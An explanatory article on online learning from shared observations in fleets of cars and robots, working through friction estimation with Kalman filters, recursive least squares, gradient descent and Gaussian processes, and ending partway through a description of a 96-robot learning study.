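# Online learning from shared observations in fleets of autonomous agents, and the risks of unreliable peers

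## What does it mean for a fleet to learn online from shared observations?

Online learning is machine learning in which a system keeps updating its predictions after each new piece of data while it is in use. An *agent* is any machine or program, such as a car or a warehouse robot, that acts on its own predictions. Agents that send one another information form a *fleet*, and an agent's *peers* are the other members. A *shared observation*, or *report*, is anything a peer sends about what it has seen, from a camera image to a line of text. Reports let an agent adjust to a hazard it has not met yet, within seconds of a peer meeting it, but a wrong report reaches the agent just as fast.

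Road friction monitoring shows how large such fleets have become. The Swedish Transport Administration now buys friction data from ordinary passenger cars. ETSC's *Sweden uses real-time car data to detect slippy roads* (2025) reports that these cars supply 300 million measurement points, compared with the 3,000 that dedicated test vehicles used to supply. Car makers were already using the same kind of data to warn other cars of their own brand about ice, according to Luleå University of Technology's *New research enables private cars to inform the Swedish Transport Administration* (2026).

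### A car approaching a bridge

Suppose a car is approaching a bridge on a winter morning. The road so far has been dry, but that is little evidence that the bridge is clear, because ice can cover a bridge before it forms on the approach. Weather Guys' *Why do bridges ice before the road?* (2017) explains that a bridge loses heat from its top, sides and underside, while a road on solid ground gets some heat back from the earth below.

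The car needs to know the friction coefficient, a number for how well tyres grip the surface. *Friction as a Measure of Slippery Road Surfaces* (Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola, 2022) defines it as the horizontal force on a tyre that is close to slipping, divided by the vertical force that presses the tyre onto the road. It equals the maximum deceleration the surface allows, as a fraction of the acceleration of gravity, *g* (9.81 m/s²). The coefficient is about 0.80 ± 0.10 on dry asphalt and can be as low as 0.20 on hard ice. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed and *μ* the friction coefficient. From 100 km/h, a car stops in about 50 metres on dry asphalt and about 200 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.20.

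The car's estimate for the bridge is 0.80, with a variance of 0.04. The true value is 0.20.

The 0.80 is the mean of the estimate, which is the software's best single guess and the centre of the range of values it treats as possible. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how wide that range is. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it has the same units as the coefficient. Here the standard deviation is 0.2, so anything between 0.60 and 1.00 would be unremarkable. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a coefficient of 0.20 or less has a probability of about one in 740. The car's estimate is wrong, but the software assigns it fairly low uncertainty.

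Peers that have already crossed the bridge send reports of the grip they found, and these reports have variances too. Luleå University of Technology quotes Sofia Sollén, an engineer who validated the Swedish data, as saying that braking events that trigger a car's anti-lock system give highly reliable information, while other on-board systems detect slipperiness earlier and over a wider area but with greater uncertainty. A report from hard braking therefore has a smaller variance than one from gentler driving.

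The car could in principle detect the ice on the bridge itself, but probably not in time. Ojala (2026) points out in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that friction barely shows in a car's sensor data until a tyre nears the limit of its grip. A car driving over ice at a steady speed therefore collects almost no evidence of the ice until it brakes, when it is already on the bridge.

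### The online loop, and how to score it

An online learner repeats one cycle. It predicts, acts on the prediction, receives data, updates, and predicts again. For the car this means predicting the friction on the next stretch, choosing a speed to suit, taking in its own sensor readings and its peers' reports, and revising the prediction before the stretch after that. (Batch learning, the more familiar kind, fits a model to a stored dataset first and releases it afterwards.)

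The standard textbook treatment reduces the cycle to a guessing game. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) opens with a game in which, each round, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, the learner guesses it, and the opponent reveals it. The learner's score is the squared difference between the guess and the number, which is one example of a *loss*, a measure of how bad a prediction was. The learner can't expect zero loss when the opponent may pick any number, so its loss is compared with that of a guess that stays the same every round. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best such fixed guess, chosen after seeing all the numbers.

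Suppose the car predicts the friction on one stretch of road on four successive mornings. It uses a simple strategy that Orabona analyses, predicting 0.50 on the first morning and the average of the friction values seen so far on each later morning.

| Morning | Prediction | Actual friction | Loss | Loss of always guessing 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
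| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The best fixed guess is 0.60, the average of the four actual values. The regret is 0.29 − 0.14 = 0.15.

Orabona proves that after *T* rounds the regret of this strategy is at most 4 + 4 ln *T*, even if the opponent picks each number after seeing the guess. This holds because the *t*-th number can shift a running average by no more than 1/*t*, so the learner is never far from the best guess to date. For four mornings the bound is 9.5, which is too loose to be useful because the total loss cannot exceed 4. After 1,000 rounds it is about 32, or 0.03 per round, and the per-round figure keeps shrinking. Theorists want an online learner's regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because its average excess loss then tends to zero.

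A learner can have low regret and still predict badly, because regret here only compares it with the best fixed guess. If the road is dry on two mornings (0.80) and icy on two (0.20), the best fixed guess is 0.50, which is wrong by 0.30 every day. A learner could match that guess exactly and still drive onto the ice too fast. Orabona discusses comparing the learner with a changing sequence of guesses in a later chapter. Squared loss also penalizes high and low guesses equally when they are wrong by the same amount, though only a high guess sends a car off the road.

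Fleets face a further difficulty because the learner computes its loss from the data it receives. If those data are false, it can record a very low loss on them. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by defining regret using the average loss of the honest participants only. Analysts can reason about this quantity, but the people who run such a system cannot calculate it because they do not know which participants are honest.

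Data may also never arrive. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter whose users correct it only on the messages that reach their inbox. A car that never brakes on the bridge likewise gets no feedback on its prediction. Peers supply some of the missing data, but perhaps least when roads are slippery and the data is most needed. The Aurora program's *Assessment of Connected Vehicle Friction Measurement Data* (2024), written by staff of the data supplier NIRA Dynamics for a group of American highway agencies, lists loss of coverage during low-friction events among the project's challenges.

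### What peers send, and by what route

A peer that has crossed the bridge could send its raw sensor data, such as camera frames or laser scans of the surface. It could also send features, which are the intermediate numbers a neural network computes from that data, or only the objects it has detected. The receiving vehicle then merges what it receives with what it has sensed itself. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 400 publications, uses the field's names for the three kinds of merging: early fusion for raw data, intermediate fusion for features, and late fusion for detected objects.

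Friction reports mostly contain finished results. In the system the Aurora program evaluated, each car sends an upper and a lower value for the friction. A cloud service combines these values from ten minutes of traffic on each 75-foot piece of road by keeping the lowest upper value and the highest lower value. One car's report can therefore set either figure, although the service validates the measurements before it uses them.

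Two other kinds of report are further removed from the sensor data. A peer can send a model update, which contains the parameters it has learned but none of the data it learned them from. The participants in Dong and colleagues' analysis communicate this way, partly to keep their data private. Agents built on language models can also send text, such as "ice on the bridge, slow down". Hu and colleagues find that the evidence for driving systems that coordinate through language still comes mainly from simulation.

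The choice of what to share affects how much a receiver can check. An image of the bridge may show the ice even if the sender misinterpreted it. A bare "0.80" gives the receiver nothing to inspect, and a set of changed parameters is even harder for a person to read.

Agents can share reports through a server or peer to peer. In a server layout, every agent sends its reports to a central computer, which combines them and distributes the result. *Connected fleet reveals invisible black ice hotspots* (2026), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, describes such a system. More than two million cars send friction values to a central platform within seconds, and the platform passes them on to the whole fleet. By the company's count, the German part of the fleet registered about 2.54 million slipperiness alerts in December 2025 and January 2026, seven times as many as a year earlier. In a peer-to-peer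 layout, agents send reports directly to one another. Volvo has run cloud-based warnings of slippery roads since 2016, and Auto Express' *New Volvo connected car tech can warn other cars of pedestrians* reports that an upgrade will also pass warnings to cars of other brands that have vehicle-to-vehicle radio.

Some designs fall in between. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) proposes that each car exchange at most twenty WiFi packets with equipment along a designated section of road. In simulation, the largest error in the estimated friction coefficient was below 10%.

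A server can compare all the reports about one bridge, which makes an odd one easier to spot, but if the server gets the answer wrong, so does every car. Without a server, each agent has to judge the reports it receives, usually with fewer of them to compare.

### What a report can change

A report can change an agent's *state estimate*, which is what the agent currently believes about its surroundings, or its *model*, which is what it has learned about how things behave and will use again elsewhere. The same false number does very different damage depending on which one it changes.

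Position is a typical state estimate. The filter in Ojala's method tracks a car's coordinates, heading, speed and wheel rotation, and corrects them with each new set of readings. If a peer reports a stationary lorry 20 metres further along the road than it really is, the car's estimate of the lorry's position will be off by 20 metres. The error may be dangerous while it lasts, but it disappears within a few readings once the car's own camera and radar pick up the lorry, and it doesn't affect later estimates.

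When a fleet learns a model from faulty observations, the error persists. *Road Friction Estimation for Connected Vehicles using Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) proposes to predict where roads will become slippery by combining past friction data from connected cars with data from weather stations. If the cars' records wrongly show good grip on freezing nights, such a model learns to treat freezing nights as safe. The error then affects predictions for other roads and later winters, and one accurate reading from one bridge does little to correct it. Using the same model in more places spreads the error further. The simulations in *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* showed only a marginal drop in accuracy when one common model served all the curved sections of road. This makes a common model attractive, but a fault in it affects every curve.

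An estimate of the bridge's friction this morning is a state estimate. Errors in such estimates usually fade as new sensor data arrive, but ordinary driving provides hardly any new data about friction. Ojala compared several methods that estimate friction while the car is moving, using a simulated route full of hard braking and sharp turns. The mean error was between 0.26 and 0.29 for the basic versions, and between 0.10 and 0.14 for versions that ignore moments when the tyres provide no information about friction. For comparison, the difference between dry asphalt and hard ice is 0.60. Ojala expects his own method, which works on recorded data, to do worse in natural driving because tyres reach their limit less often, and the same presumably holds for the others. A false report about the bridge may therefore go uncorrected until the car brakes.

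### Three ways for a report to be wrong

Random error scatters reports around the truth, some too high and some too low. Haavasoja and Pilli-Sihvola drove a car with an optical sensor, which assesses ice by its appearance, and an accelerometer, which measures actual braking. The two readings typically differed by about 0.05. Such errors tend to cancel when an agent averages many reports.

Systematic error pushes every report in the same direction, so averaging many reports gives a more precise estimate that is still wrong. The same paper describes friction meters that divide the change in speed by the braking time. Because the effective braking time is hard to determine, these meters tend to read too low, and in one test run the reading was more than a third below the true deceleration. A fleet whose meters read too low would slow down unnecessarily, and one whose meters read too high would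 speed up on ice. Even a car that correctly reports its own grip on studded tyres can mislead a car on summer tyres.

The third source is deliberate falsehood, where somebody picks the number for its effect. A liar's reports need not scatter around the truth or repeat a constant offset, so a liar can send 0.80 from the icy bridge today after a month of accurate reports. Computer scientists use the term *Byzantine* for a peer that may send anything at all, and Dong and colleagues apply it to participants who send wrong messages intentionally or unintentionally. If the approaching car receives a report of 0.80 from the bridge, it can't tell from that number alone whether a noisy sensor, a badly calibrated one or a lie produced it.

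## How does an agent change its prediction when a report arrives?

Suppose the car approaching the bridge trusts every report. Two cars that have just crossed each report a friction coefficient of 0.20 with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). The car's own estimate is still 0.80 with a variance of 0.04. Its software has to calculate how far to move that estimate towards the reports. Three common methods are the Kalman filter, online gradient descent and Gaussian process regression.

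### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter weights each piece of information by its *precision*, which is one divided by its variance. Engineers use it for tasks such as radar tracking and inertial navigation. Chiani, Petris and Win (2026) derive the filter from ordinary least squares in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*.

Let the estimate have mean *m* and variance *P*, and let a report have value *z* and variance *R*. The update then takes three steps:

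- gain: *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)
- new mean: *m* + *K*(*z* − *m*)
- new variance: (1 − *K*)*P*

When a report arrives, the agent moves its estimate toward the reported value, and the gain is the fraction of the distance it moves. The gain is close to 1 when the report is much more precise than the estimate, and close to 0 when the report is much less precise.

| Report | Gain | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
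| First 0.20 | 0.04/0.05 = 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.04 → 0.008 |
| Second 0.20 | 0.008/0.018 = 0.44 | 0.32 → 0.267 | 0.008 → 0.0044 |

The second report is identical to the first but moves the estimate much less, because the estimate is now more precise. The new estimate, 0.267, is still too high. It implies that the car can stop from 100 km/h in about 150 metres, but on the actual ice it needs about 200. It takes eight such reports to bring the estimate below 0.22.

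How far a report moves the mean depends heavily on the car's starting variance. With a starting variance of 1, a single report would have moved the mean to 0.206, but with a variance of 0.001, the same report would have moved it only to 0.745. Chiani and colleagues note that engineers often choose a large starting variance when they have no reliable prior information.

The car could also have waited for both reports and done one batch calculation. The three precisions are 25, 100 and 100, so the weighted average is (25 × 0.80 + 100 × 0.20 + 100 × 0.20)/225 = 0.267, with a variance of 1/225 = 0.0044. These numbers are the same as before because each report adds a term to two running sums, and the totals don't depend on whether the terms arrive together or one at a time.

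The match holds beyond this example. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) proves it for linear regression with Gaussian noise and unchanging parameters, and *On State Estimation in Multi-Sensor Fusion Navigation* (2024) proves it for linear navigation systems that merge several sensors. Both results rest on Bayes' rule, which multiplies the agent's prior belief by the likelihood of each new observation. The agent can therefore discard a report after using it and keep only the mean and variance. The calculation is no longer exact with a neural network, so *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) uses approximations, which may not reproduce the batch answer.

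A full Kalman filter also has a prediction step before each correction. The sun may melt the ice, or a lorry may salt the road, so the filter adds some variance for the time that has passed. The calculation above adds none because the reports arrive moments apart. If the filter adds 0.01 for an hour without reports, the variance rises from 0.0044 to 0.0144, and the gain for the next report is 0.59 instead of 0.31. If engineers set this extra variance too low, the estimate lags behind changes in the road, and if they set it too high, the estimate overreacts to noise in the reports.

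The same equations work for several linked quantities at once, so a report about one quantity can change an agent's estimate of another that no sensor has measured. In an example from Chiani and colleagues, a robot moves along a line and measures only its position. A position reading 0.2 metres short of the prediction also lowers the robot's estimated speed, from 4 to about 3.92 metres per second.

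### Recursive least squares and forgetting

A fleet that learns how friction depends on temperature can predict ice on bridges that none of its agents has crossed yet. *Recursive least squares* applies the Kalman idea to this kind of regression, estimating the model's coefficients instead of the friction of one bridge. After each report, it corrects the coefficients in proportion to the prediction error. *Regularization-Induced Bias and Consistency in Recursive Least Squares* (2021) shows that the coefficients always equal those of a batch fit to the same data, while requiring much less computing and memory.

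Let the model be friction = *a* + *b* × temperature, with *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.05 per degree Celsius. A peer reports 0.20 at −2 °C, where the model predicts 0.40. The update is

- new coefficients = old coefficients + **P****φ**(*y* − prediction)/(1 + **φ**ᵀ**P****φ**)

where *y* is the report, **φ** is the pair (1, −2) that multiplies the coefficients, and **P** holds their variances relative to the variance of a report. If these are 1 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, the new coefficients are 0.417 and 0.067. The prediction at −2 °C falls to 0.28. The prediction at −4 °C falls from 0.30 to 0.15, although no car has reported from a road that cold.

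This version gives a report from last winter as much weight as one from this morning. To let the model follow changes, engineers multiply the weight of all earlier data by a *forgetting factor* *λ*, slightly below 1, whenever a new report arrives. *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation* (2022) gives the error from *n* reports ago a weight of *λⁿ* in the sum of squared errors to be minimized. These weights add up to 1/(1 − *λ*), so a learner with *λ* = 0.9 has an effective memory of about 10 reports.

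A short memory makes predictions noisier. The table applies forgetting to the simplest regression, which fits a single constant. After 100 reports of 0.80, the bridge freezes and five reports of 0.20 follow. The last column gives the standard deviation that random report errors would cause in the prediction if the road stayed the same for a long time.

| Forgetting factor | Effective memory | Estimate after five icy reports | Lasting random error |
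|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all reports | 0.77 | tends to 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Only the learner with a memory of two reports gets close to the truth in time, but two wrong reports in a row would also mislead it. Forgetting has the same effect as the variance a Kalman filter adds between reports. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Developed from Recursive Least Squares Forgetting Algorithms* (2024) makes this link exact by deriving the Kalman filter from a least squares problem with a suitable kind of forgetting.

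Forgetting can also erase knowledge that new reports don't replace. If every report for a few weeks comes from mild weather at much the same temperature, the learner keeps discounting its old evidence about the effect of temperature and receives no new evidence. With *λ* = 0.9, the variance of the unobserved part of the model grows about eightfold over 20 reports. The first report from a freezing morning then changes that part of the model unusually far, whether or not the report is correct. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) compensates by using different treatment for the parts of the model that new data inform and the parts they don't.

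### Online gradient descent

Online gradient descent needs no variances. It looks at the slope of the loss at the current prediction and takes a step downhill:

- new prediction = old prediction − *η* × gradient

The gradient is the slope and *η* is the *step size*. If the step leads outside the allowed range, here 0 to 1, the learner uses the nearest allowed value.

We can use half the squared error as the loss, as *Distributed Online Linear Regression* (Yuan, Proutiere and Shi, 2019) does. The gradient of this loss is the prediction minus the report. With a step size of 0.5, the first report of 0.20 moves the car's prediction from 0.80 to 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.50. The second moves it to 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35. The Kalman filter reached 0.267 from the same reports because its gain, which corresponds to the step size, was 0.80 for the first report and 0.44 for the second. The filter calculated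 its gain from the variances, whereas an engineer has to choose the step size.

A step size of 1 would copy the latest report, and a step size of 0.1 would leave the prediction at 0.69 after both reports. With this loss, a constant step size *η* is the same as a forgetting factor of 1 − *η*, so a step size of 0.5 gives the learner an effective memory of two reports.

A constant step size works badly when the reports keep disagreeing. Suppose the bridge alternates daily between 0.80 and 0.20. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction ends up at 0.60 on days when the answer is 0.20, and at 0.40 on days when it is 0.80. The loss is 0.08 a day, while a constant guess of 0.50 would lose 0.045. The regret therefore grows by 0.035 every day for as long as the learner runs.

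The general argument follows the distance between the prediction and the best fixed guess. Let *D* be the width of the allowed range and *G* the steepest possible slope. Orabona shows that the regret after *T* rounds with a constant step size is at most

- *D*²/(2*η*) + *ηG*²*T*/2

The first term is the regret that builds up while the agent moves towards the best guess, which takes longer with small steps. The second is the regret from reacting to each report only after predicting, and it grows with every round unless the steps get smaller. A step size of *D*/(*G*√*T*) balances the two and gives a regret of at most *DG*√*T*. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, the agent can use *D*/(*G*√*t*) in round *t*, for which *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a bound of 1.5*DG*√*T*.

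These bounds hold for any *convex* loss, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The proof doesn't require the data to follow any pattern, but it does use the limited range. Yuan and colleagues, who study gradient descent in a network of learners, prove a bound of order √*T* when the range is bounded, but only one of order *T*^(3/4) when it isn't.

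No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √*T* for all convex losses. In the textbook's proof, a coin toss in each round decides whether the loss rises or falls with the prediction, so any prediction has an expected loss of zero. But over *T* tosses the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √*T*, so the best fixed prediction in hindsight has a total loss below zero by an amount of that order.

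Squared error allows faster learning because it is *strongly convex*, meaning its graph curves upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. If *α* measures that curvature, a step size of 1/(*αt*) gives a regret of at most (*G*²/2*α*)(1 + ln *T*). In the friction example, *D*, *G* and *α* are all 1, so after 1,000 rounds the √*T* bound is about 47 and the logarithmic bound is about 4.

With half the squared error as the loss, a step size of 1/*t* exactly reproduces the running average from the four-morning example. For the same predictions, the gradient analysis tightens Orabona's bound on the original, unhalved loss from 4 + 4 ln *T* to 1 + ln *T*.

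Choosing the guess that would have done best so far, as the running average does, can fail badly for other convex losses. Orabona gives a sequence of linear losses for which the best past guess jumps from one end of the range to the other every round. An agent that follows this rule loses about 1 per round, while an agent that always guesses the middle loses nothing. Gradient descent avoids this by changing the guess only slightly each round.

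Steps that shrink over time are right for competing with a fixed guess, but they adapt too slowly when conditions change suddenly, as when a road freezes overnight. With a step size of 1/*t*, the hundredth report moves the prediction by only 1% of the error. The engineer can't try several step sizes on the incoming data and keep the best because, as Orabona points out, an online learner sees its data only once.

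### Gaussian process regression

The Kalman calculation treated the bridge as a single place. Gaussian process regression predicts friction along the whole road, with a variance for every point. It needs a *kernel*, a function *κ*(*x*, *x*′) that says how closely the values at two places *x* and *x*′ should agree. A common choice, which Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Quality or Quantity?*, use as an example, is

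- *κ*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp(−*d*²/2*ℓ*²)

where *d* is the distance between the places, *s*² is the variance before any data arrive, and *ℓ* is a length over which the agreement fades. With *m* as the starting mean, the prediction at a place *x* is

- mean: *m* + **k**ᵀ(**C** + *R***I**)⁻¹(**y** − *m*)
- variance: *σ*²(*x*) = *κ*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**C** + *R***I**)⁻¹**k**

Here **y** contains the reported values, **k** contains the kernel values between *x* and each reported place, and **C** contains the kernel values between every pair of reported places. *R* is again the variance of a report, and **I** is the identity matrix, so adding *R***I** to **C** adds *R* to each diagonal entry.

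For the bridge, let *s*² be 0.04, *ℓ* 100 metres and *m* 0.80. After the two reports of 0.20 the predictions are:

| Distance from the bridge | Predicted friction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 100 m | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 200 m | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 300 m | 0.79 | 0.20 |

At the bridge itself, the Gaussian process gives the same updated prediction as the Kalman filter. This is because, as *Batch learning equals online learning in Bayesian supervised learning* (2025) notes, adding data to a Gaussian process one point at a time is equivalent to the Kalman update.

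The kernel can also make a wrong prediction more certain. A reading of 0.80, with a variance of 0.01, from the dry road 100 metres before the bridge leaves the predicted friction on the bridge at 0.80 and cuts its variance from 0.04 to 0.028. This happens because the kernel does not distinguish the bridge from the road around it. An engineer could reduce the problem by describing each place by its temperature and whether it is on a bridge, as well as its position.

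Under certain assumptions, the variance also gives a hard limit on the error. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *COIN-GP*, use the bound

- |mean − truth| ≤ √*β* · *σ*(*x*)

with *β* = *Γ*² − **d**ᵀ(**C** + *w*²**I**)⁻¹**d** + *M*. Here **d** lists the reports minus the starting mean, *M* is the number of reports, and *w* is a limit that no report's error may exceed. For the bound, *w*² takes the place of *R* in the formulas for the mean and variance. *Γ* limits how large and how abrupt the true function's departures from the starting mean can be. The bound is not a statement of probability, and if the assumptions hold it holds everywhere on the road.

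Setting *w* = 0.1 leaves the bridge calculation unchanged. The smallest *Γ* that allows a drop of 0.60 at the bridge is 3. Then *β* = 9 − 8 + 2 = 3, and the limit on the error at the bridge is √3 × 0.067, or about 0.12, compared with an actual error of 0.067. With *Γ* = 4 the limit would be 0.21, so the guarantee depends on how accurately someone judges the smoothness of the road. Further reports from the bridge barely lower the limit, which levels off at about 0.10 because the assumptions allow every report to be wrong by 0.1 in the same direction.

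Yang and colleagues argue in *COIN-GP* that real physical systems broadly satisfy the smoothness assumption, and give friction models as one example. This is plausible for the way friction varies with speed inside a machine, but less so for a road surface that changes from dry asphalt to ice at the edge of a bridge, because a sudden jump is incompatible with any finite *Γ*.

The other drawback of a Gaussian process is that updates take longer as reports accumulate. A Kalman filter for one bridge does the same small calculation for every report, but a Gaussian process keeps all its reports and has to invert a matrix with one row for each. The computation time grows with the cube of the number of reports, so twice as many take about eight times as long. The method in *Quality or Quantity?* deletes some of the stored data so that agents can continue to update in real time. Keeping the reports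 does let an agent remove one it finds out was false and recalculate, which a Kalman filter that has kept only a mean and a variance can't do.

### What each rule assumes about the sender

The Kalman filter assumes that a report's error is zero on average, that its stated variance is correct, and that its error is unrelated to the errors in other reports. Chiani and colleagues treat the variances as perfectly known in their derivation, although they add that engineers usually tune them by trial and error. If the sender states the variance, it also controls how much weight the report gets. For example, a report with a stated variance of 0.0001 would have moved the car's first estimate 99.8% of the way to the reported value.

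The filter's variance doesn't show when reports conflict either, because its formula doesn't include the reported values. Suppose the two reports from the bridge had been 0.20 and 0.80. The mean would be 0.53 and the variance 0.0044, the same as when the reports agreed. The car would be very confident of a value that neither peer had reported. Gaussian process regression has the same weakness.

Recursive least squares in its basic form gives every report of the same age equal weight, so it assumes that all senders are equally reliable. Online gradient descent assumes nothing about the sender, but low regret does not guarantee accurate predictions when the reports are false. It does limit how far a single report can move the prediction, to at most 0.5 when the step size is 0.5 and friction values lie between 0 and 1. That limit disappears when a server averages whole models sent by participants,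 and Dong and colleagues point out that false messages can then make the regret arbitrarily large.

The Gaussian process bound requires every report to lie within *w* of the truth. A lying peer can break this condition at will, which can endanger any car that brakes according to the bound. An honest peer with a badly calibrated sensor can also break it, for example by reporting 0.35 on the icy bridge when *w* = 0.1.

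## How does this differ from batch learning on stored data, and which do fleets use?

In the linear Gaussian case, online learning gives the same answer as a batch fit to the same stored reports, so neither method is inherently more accurate. They differ in how soon the answer is ready, what happens to old data, and whether anybody can test the model before a car relies on it. Working fleets usually combine the two.

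### Speed, cost and testing

Suppose a road crew resurfaces the bridge and its dry friction falls from 0.80 to 0.65. If engineers retrain the fleet's model once a month, the cars may keep predicting 0.80 for weeks. An online learner with a step size of 0.5 and one report a day halves its error daily and is within 0.01 of the new value after four days.

Engineers call this kind of change *drift*: the relation between a model's inputs and the right prediction no longer matches the stored data. A batch model can't adapt to drift until somebody retrains it, while an online learner adapts automatically. But the online learner also adapts to four days of reports from a broken sensor, whereas the delay before batch retraining gives engineers time to notice the fault.

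An online update usually costs about the same for the millionth report as for the tenth, while a batch fit goes through the whole dataset again. Refitting after each of 1,000 reports would mean processing 500,500 reports in total, compared with 1,000 for the online learner. Engineers avoid that cost by refitting rarely, which is why batch models are often out of date. (Gaussian processes are the exception.)

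Batch learning is much easier to check. Engineers can search the stored reports for duplicates and implausible values, then measure the model's errors on held-back data before deciding whether to release it. An online learner may have changed by the time such a test finishes. Its engineers can reject reports outside a plausible range and keep an earlier version to return to, but they have tested the update rule rather than the model the cars will be using tomorrow.

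### Why the two answers diverge

Online and batch answers match reliably only when the report has a straight-line relation to the unknown quantity. Suppose a peer reports its stopping distance instead of a friction coefficient. From 100 km/h, that distance follows a curve, about 39.3/*μ* metres. A common kind of online filter replaces the curve with its tangent at the current estimate. If that estimate is 0.80, the tangent falls by about 61 metres per unit of friction. If the peer needed 197 metres to stop, 147 more than the car expected, the filter estimates a coefficient of −1.6, which is impossible. A batch fit that has kept the report can try other coefficients on the original curve until it reaches 0.20, which matches the report.

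A more careful filter can do the same search for the report it has just received, but not for earlier reports, because it has already reduced them to a mean and a variance using tangents at estimates it has since replaced. Neural networks have the same problem with millions of parameters, and the order in which the data arrive can affect the parameters' final values.

When conditions drift, an ordinary batch fit estimates the average over the stored period, while an online learner that discounts old reports estimates the present value. That is why, after 100 dry reports and five icy ones, the average was 0.77 and the learner with a memory of two reports predicted 0.22, with no error in either calculation.

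Online and batch learning also give different answers when the online learner discards old data. In the previous section's model, friction = *a* + *b* × temperature, winter reports of 0.20 at −2 °C and 0.80 at 10 °C give the line 0.30 + 0.05 × temperature. In summer, peers report 0.80 at both 10 °C and 20 °C, but the line predicts 1.30 at 20 °C. Online gradient descent with a small constant step size shifts the coefficients until the model fits the summer reports, at *a* = 0.80 and *b* = 0. The model then predicts 0.80 at −2 °C too, so it no longer predicts low friction on ice. A batch fit to one report from each of the three temperatures still predicts 0.28 at −2 °C.

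Every report in this example was true, but the summer reports changed the two numbers that the winter prediction also depended on. Researchers call a severe form of this problem in neural networks *catastrophic forgetting*: training on a new task alters parameters that an old task depends on, and performance on the old task collapses. The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes stored data into each update. Replay makes the learner partly a batch learner again, and someone has to decide which data to keep.

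### Turning an online run into a fixed model

A fleet can also learn online for a while and then stop. *Online-to-batch conversion* averages the parameters of the online learner's successive models and keeps the result as a fixed model. If the loss is convex and the data are independent draws from one unchanging source, the expected loss of this averaged model exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most the expected regret divided by the number of rounds. The bound holds because the learner made each prediction before seeing the outcome, so its average loss is a fair estimate of its loss on new data. In the friction example, the logarithmic regret bound of about 4 after 1,000 rounds limits the excess expected loss to about 0.004.

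The guarantee fails under drift, and a neural network's loss isn't convex, so teams that train robots online tend to pick one late version of the network, freeze it and test it.

### Robots that learn while they work

Three studies from 2026 used fleets of two-armed robots made by AgiBot. All three began with a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. The teams first trained this *policy*, the term for a model that chooses actions, on stored data. The robots then ran it, sent recordings of their runs to a central learner, and received new versions of the policy as they worked.

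In *SOP*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2026) used ten robots to restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes. A person took over a robot when it was about to fail, and the learner trained on these corrections. New parameters reached the robots within seconds to tens of seconds, and each robot switched to them only at a safe point, such as between runs. To limit forgetting, the learner gave each task equal weight and drew 20% to 80% of each task's training data from the new recordings and the rest from stored demonstrations. After three hours, the shared policy succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials, depending on the task.

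The same team compared online learning with collecting more stored data. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised the success rate of a partly trained policy from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of online learning raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Several robots can run at once, so those three hours may be as many as twelve robot-hours with the four robots the team used for its smaller experiments, still far fewer than 80. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that the policy's own runs are full of its particular mistakes, which demonstrations by skilled people seldom contain. They leave open whether such a fleet could keep acquiring new skills without catastrophic forgetting.

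In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 robots. Some tasks, such as brewing tea, take three to five minutes and thousands of small movements, and the only reward comes at the end if the run succeeds. The learner therefore trains a second network to estimate, from any moment in a run, how well the run is likely to end. It then adjusts the policy towards movements with higher estimates, so it can learn from failed runs as well as successful ones.

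The second network predicts a range of possible values instead of a single number, and the learner uses a more cautious value from that range when it is wide. When the team replaced the range with a single number, the average score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78. During the online stage, the team froze the part of the policy that interprets images and language and updated only the part that generates movements.

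The average score over all eight tasks was 0.88 after training on stored data and 0.95 after four hours of online learning, which added about 60 robot-hours of new recordings. The paper's abstract reports this as a 95% success rate, but the average mixes two measures. For the four grocery tasks, it is the share of successful runs. For the four long tasks, human evaluators scored each step and gave half a point for a step that needed one retry, so a run could miss a step and still score well. Wang and colleagues also list as a limitation that the method doesn't explicitly model safety.

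### The 96-robot study

Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, wanted to do without human corrections once the robots were at work. They first trained a policy for each task on demonstrations and corrections. After that, operators only reset the scene and marked each run as a success or a failure. The loop has four steps:

1. The robots run the current policy and send in their recordings. Successful runs go into a shared store that holds only recent ones.
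2. For each failed run, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end. It looks for the most similar stretches in the successful runs, from any robot, and usually keeps the ten closest, with a second added on either side.
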